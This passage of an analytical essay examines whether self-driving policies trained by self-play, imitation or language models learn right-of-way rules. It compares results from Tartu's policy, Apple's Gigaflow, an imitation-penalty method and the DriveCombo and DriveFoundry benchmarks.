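Practice did teach it some traffic habits. In 128 staged turns that began in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before turning in all but one. Turning from the wrong lane risks cutting across another car, so learning to avoid collisions probably helps teach this habit. It doesn't teach a car which road has priority, because two cars can cross safely in either order as long as both follow the same one.

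The policy behaved inconsistently at crosswalks. In 64 scenes with a pedestrian waiting at the side of the road, the car stopped in 39%. When the same pedestrians walked across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and passed in front of them in 15%. Sisask and colleagues count both stopping and passing behind as yielding, for a total of 85%. That is generous, because the simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, while a real person might flinch or slow down if a car aimed for the space just behind her.

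Cars might learn right of way better if the pedestrians they train with are also learning. *SHRED* (2026) describes self-play in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians train together, each with their own movements, goals and rewards. But pedestrians trained with cars that don't stop may learn to wait, and then the cars would never need to learn to stop.

Sisask and colleagues also watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations by their policy in CARLA:

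| What happened | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| No other vehicle was there, or none that the car had to deal with | 62% |
| The car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign | 24% |
| The car didn't stop and created a dangerous situation | 14% |

Only the last group, about 16 violations, clearly involves a failure to yield. Most of the others resemble Tesla's rolling stops. The sample leaves out cars that stopped correctly and then pulled out in front of someone, because CARLA doesn't record that as a violation. Failing to yield at four-way stops also caused two of the policy's 15 collisions with vehicles in the CARLA tests.

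### A private rule that works

Identical cars can agree on an order without communicating because each sees the junction from a different position, so the same rule has them do different things. Suppose they settle on the rule that the car coming from the left goes first. The car that sees the other on its right goes, and the other waits. They never collide, and each perfectly predicts what the other will do.

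Human drivers in Germany follow the opposite rule and yield to traffic from the right. When a human driver approaches the policy's car from the right, both cars go, and when she approaches from the left, both wait. The policy would therefore do badly with human drivers at every such junction, despite its perfect record with copies of itself.

This happens because the crossing game has two stable solutions, and a reward for avoiding crashes is the same for both, while traffic law requires one of them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point to the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Diplomacy, a board game of alliances. Programs that learned those games by playing with copies of themselves developed conventions that worked with the copies but not with human partners. *SPACeR* (2025) warns of a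 similar problem with cars that maximise a reward.

A real policy also reacts to the other car, so it would often brake when the human driver didn't slow. The more likely results are late braking and standstills. In CARLA, where rule-based programs control the other cars, the Tartu policy got stuck in 17% of the scenarios. In some of these, it met an oncoming car while overtaking, and both cars stopped without making room. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating.

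### Gigaflow

The Tartu team modelled its work on Gigaflow, an Apple system that drives far better than Tartu's. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one Gigaflow policy on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, or about 9,500 years. The Tartu policy in the staged encounters had practised for 57 years and is about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The table compares the two on three sets of CARLA routes, with driving scores out of 100 and events per kilometre.

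| Routes | Driving score, Tartu | Driving score, Gigaflow | Stop signs run, Tartu | Stop signs run, Gigaflow | Vehicles hit, Tartu | Vehicles hit, Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 29 | 93 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| LAV | 17 | 99 | 2.13 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | 23 | 92 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The two policies hit other vehicles about equally often. They differ mainly in how well they obey signs and lights and follow the route, so more practice alone may not explain the difference in how often they run stop signs. The main text of the Gigaflow paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix describes one only for crossing a stop line at a red light. Gigaflow's near-perfect record at stop signs suggests that something discouraged its cars from running them, either in training or in how the team connected the policy to CARLA. Even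 if training included a penalty for running stop signs, that penalty wouldn't teach a car whom to wait for after it has stopped.

Gigaflow practised often at unsignalised junctions, because the team switched off every traffic light in a fifth of the training episodes. Training also gave every car an incentive to go first, whether or not it had priority, because each later reward was worth 0.1% less for every 0.3 seconds of delay. A ten-second wait reduced the value of everything after it by about 3%, and a one-minute wait by 18%. To counter this, the team kept red lights to ten seconds or less and exempted stationary cars from a small penalty for taking time.

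They made some of the drivers unreliable too. Up to 5% of cars occasionally failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The cars also varied in how strongly they avoided collisions, and the others couldn't tell which were careless. A private convention is less useful among such drivers, because a car that relies on it will sometimes crash. This probably helps explain why Gigaflow copes with unfamiliar traffic.

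In one test relevant to priority, the team had Gigaflow's car turn left while a scripted oncoming car either drove on at a constant speed or yielded. Gigaflow's car waited in the first case and turned in the second, and the law allows both. The test shows that the policy responds to what the other driver does, but not that it has learned who has priority, because a car that reacted only to the other car's speed would also pass.

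Gigaflow's crash results give little evidence of whether it learned right of way. In nuPlan, its car had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the team attributes none of them to the car's failure to yield. But nuPlan's simulated drivers brake for anything that pulls out ahead of them, so the car could fail to yield without causing a crash. In Gigaflow's own simulator, with settings that favoured safety, it averaged 3 million km between incidents. Every road user in that test was a copy of the same policy, so they could have avoided incidents by sharing priority rules that differ from real ones.

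### Half an hour of recorded driving

Cornelisse and colleagues try to steer self-play towards human conventions with very little data. They first train a small network to imitate a short sample of recorded driving. Then they train a new policy by self-play. It gains one point for reaching its destination, loses one for a collision or leaving the road, and is also penalised for acting differently from the first network. The equivalent of about 63 years of practice takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

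They tested the result among replayed human road users in 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings that the policy had not trained on:

| Training method | Recorded driving used | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, with fine-tuning | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation, with fine-tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play | none | 2.1% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
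| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |

Replayed drivers never brake for the tested car, so the drop in collisions from 2.1% to 0.7% is indirect evidence of better yielding, though some collisions come from other mistakes, such as following too closely. The collisions also became milder. About 50 of the 213 caused by plain self-play changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with one of the 62 caused by the version with the penalty.

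Cornelisse and colleagues report that the policy with the penalty yields more at intersections, but they judged this from videos and didn't count who went first. That policy took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for plain self-play, so some of the extra yielding may be slower driving. Thirty minutes of driving is only 200 nine-second scenes, and many of those probably contain no contested junction. That may be enough to teach a human pace, but it seems too little to teach the rules for all-way stops, roundabouts and merges.

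Some of the "human" driving in the data may also have been automated. The team imitates only the car that made each recording, because its track is usually the cleanest. Rahmani and colleagues treated the recording car in Waymo's data as automated when they compared drivers at all-way stops. If they were right, the policy may have learned some of its driving behavior from Waymo's software.

The test's collision rate can reveal a car that takes another driver's turn but not one that gives up its own, as the Tartu policy did in more than half of its encounters. A replayed driver who waited for the recorded car will wait for the tested one too, even if it hesitates. On the 200 hardest scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%, though Cornelisse and colleagues note that some of those collisions were nearly impossible to avoid.

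SPACeR uses a much larger guide, a model trained on all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's training set. Those scenes cover far more junctions, but they also include drivers who rolled through stop signs.

Self-play may not be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compares a car trained alone, among recorded vehicles and vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with one trained among up to ten copies of itself. The self-play version had no consistent advantage on six closed-loop tests, despite twice as many training updates. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained cars only against replayed drivers. The trained cars were at fault in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with replayed drivers, the lowest rate of any method they tried, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes where every car ran the trained policy. Training among drivers who won't give way therefore seems to teach yielding well, although a car that learns only this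 way may be unprepared for drivers who react.

### Asking a language model who goes first

Some newer systems use models that take in camera images and text and can answer in words. Such a model was probably trained on text that includes the traffic code, so a developer can ask it directly who has priority. The questions are usually multiple choice, with a description or pictures of a scene and four possible actions.

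*DriveCombo* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains about 70,000 such questions, based on the driving manuals and traffic codes of five countries, each with four images from CARLA. The team tested 14 models at five levels of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best commercial model and the best open one. Guessing would score 25%.

| Level | What the question tests | GPT-5 pro | GLM-4.5V |
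|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rule | 86.9 | 80.4 |
| 2 | Several fixed rules, such as signs and speed limits | 83.7 | 78.5 |
| 3 | Several rules about other road users | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| 4 | Fixed rules and other road users together | 69.8 | 68.2 |
| 5 | Rules that conflict | 44.2 | 41.9 |

Thirty human drivers scored above 98% on a sample of 100 questions from each level. The models did little better with a written description instead of images. GPT-5 pro reached 47.4% at the hardest level, so misreading the images explains only a small part of its errors.

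Letting a smaller model, Qwen3-VL 8B, reason step by step and consult the rule books didn't help much either, raising its score at the hardest level from 35.0% to 40.9%. Training it on the benchmark's own questions raised the score to 60.2%. These models date from 2025 and current ones are much stronger, so the scores are weak evidence of the best a language model can do now.

At level 5, the correct answer depends on a ranking that puts pedestrian safety first, followed by making way for emergency vehicles, officers' instructions, traffic lights, signs, road markings and, seventh, ordinary right of way between road users. Ma and colleagues give the same ranking for all five countries and cite only Chinese law for it.

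The team's method of checking the questions raises another doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote them, and the team kept a question only if Claude, GPT-5 pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted its answer. Yet all three chose the accepted answer less than half the time at level 5. They may be better at approving a good answer than at finding one, or they may approve answers too easily. The human scores support the first explanation, but people checked only 5% of the accepted questions after this step.

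The main limitation for right of way is that the levels mix yielding with speed limits, parking and headlight use, so a model could score 80% and still be poor at deciding who goes first at a T-junction.

### From answers to driving

*DriveFoundry*, which Xiaomi's car division published in November 2026, makes yielding part of the training. Its model learns to name the factors that matter in a scene and link them to one of 14 decisions, including "Yield" and "Proceed with Priority". A pedestrian's presence alone doesn't count as a factor, but a pedestrian entering the car's path does. The model also answers questions about what would change if a factor were different, and judges possible paths for safety, comfort, efficiency, legality and whether they follow the route.

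A rule-based program drafts the labels from traffic signals, speed limits and the time gaps between vehicles. A vision-language model then refines the draft, and people correct it. Time gaps show who went first more clearly than who had the right of way, so the "Proceed with Priority" label depends on the later checks to be accurate. If they fail, a driver who pushed in could be labeled as having priority.

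A separate label for going first is still useful because it lets the model learn when to go as well as when to yield. A system that learned only when to yield would have nothing to prompt it to go when it has right of way.

Xiaomi's model can also plan a path without answering any questions while driving, because the same network handles both tasks. Training a small version on all the tasks together cut the error in its predicted paths over five seconds by about 54%, with no extra computation while driving. In a closed-loop simulator, the full model had fewer close encounters than a rival almost four times its size, but it made less progress. This could be because it yields properly or because it is merely slow.

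Ma and colleagues also tested whether training on their questions improves driving. After training on DriveCombo, one model's predicted paths over the next three seconds were 17% closer to those of the recorded human drivers. Training on DriveQA, an older set of questions about single rules, had already produced more than half of that improvement. The surrounding traffic didn't react to these paths, so the test couldn't show whether anyone would have had to brake.

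The team ran UniAD and VAD, planners that don't answer questions, in a closed-loop trial on 15 short routes built from DriveCombo scenes. UniAD's driving score fell from 45.8 to 27.6, and VAD's fell from 42.4 to 26.7. These drops show that the scenes are hard, but the trial didn't test whether a model that answers questions better would also drive better in them.

The most encouraging closed-loop result is still that DRIFT scored higher on left turns across traffic when it used its language model. That comparison doesn't show whether the language model correctly identified who had priority. There doesn't seem to be a published test that asks a model who should go first at a junction and then checks whether the car it drives lets them go first.
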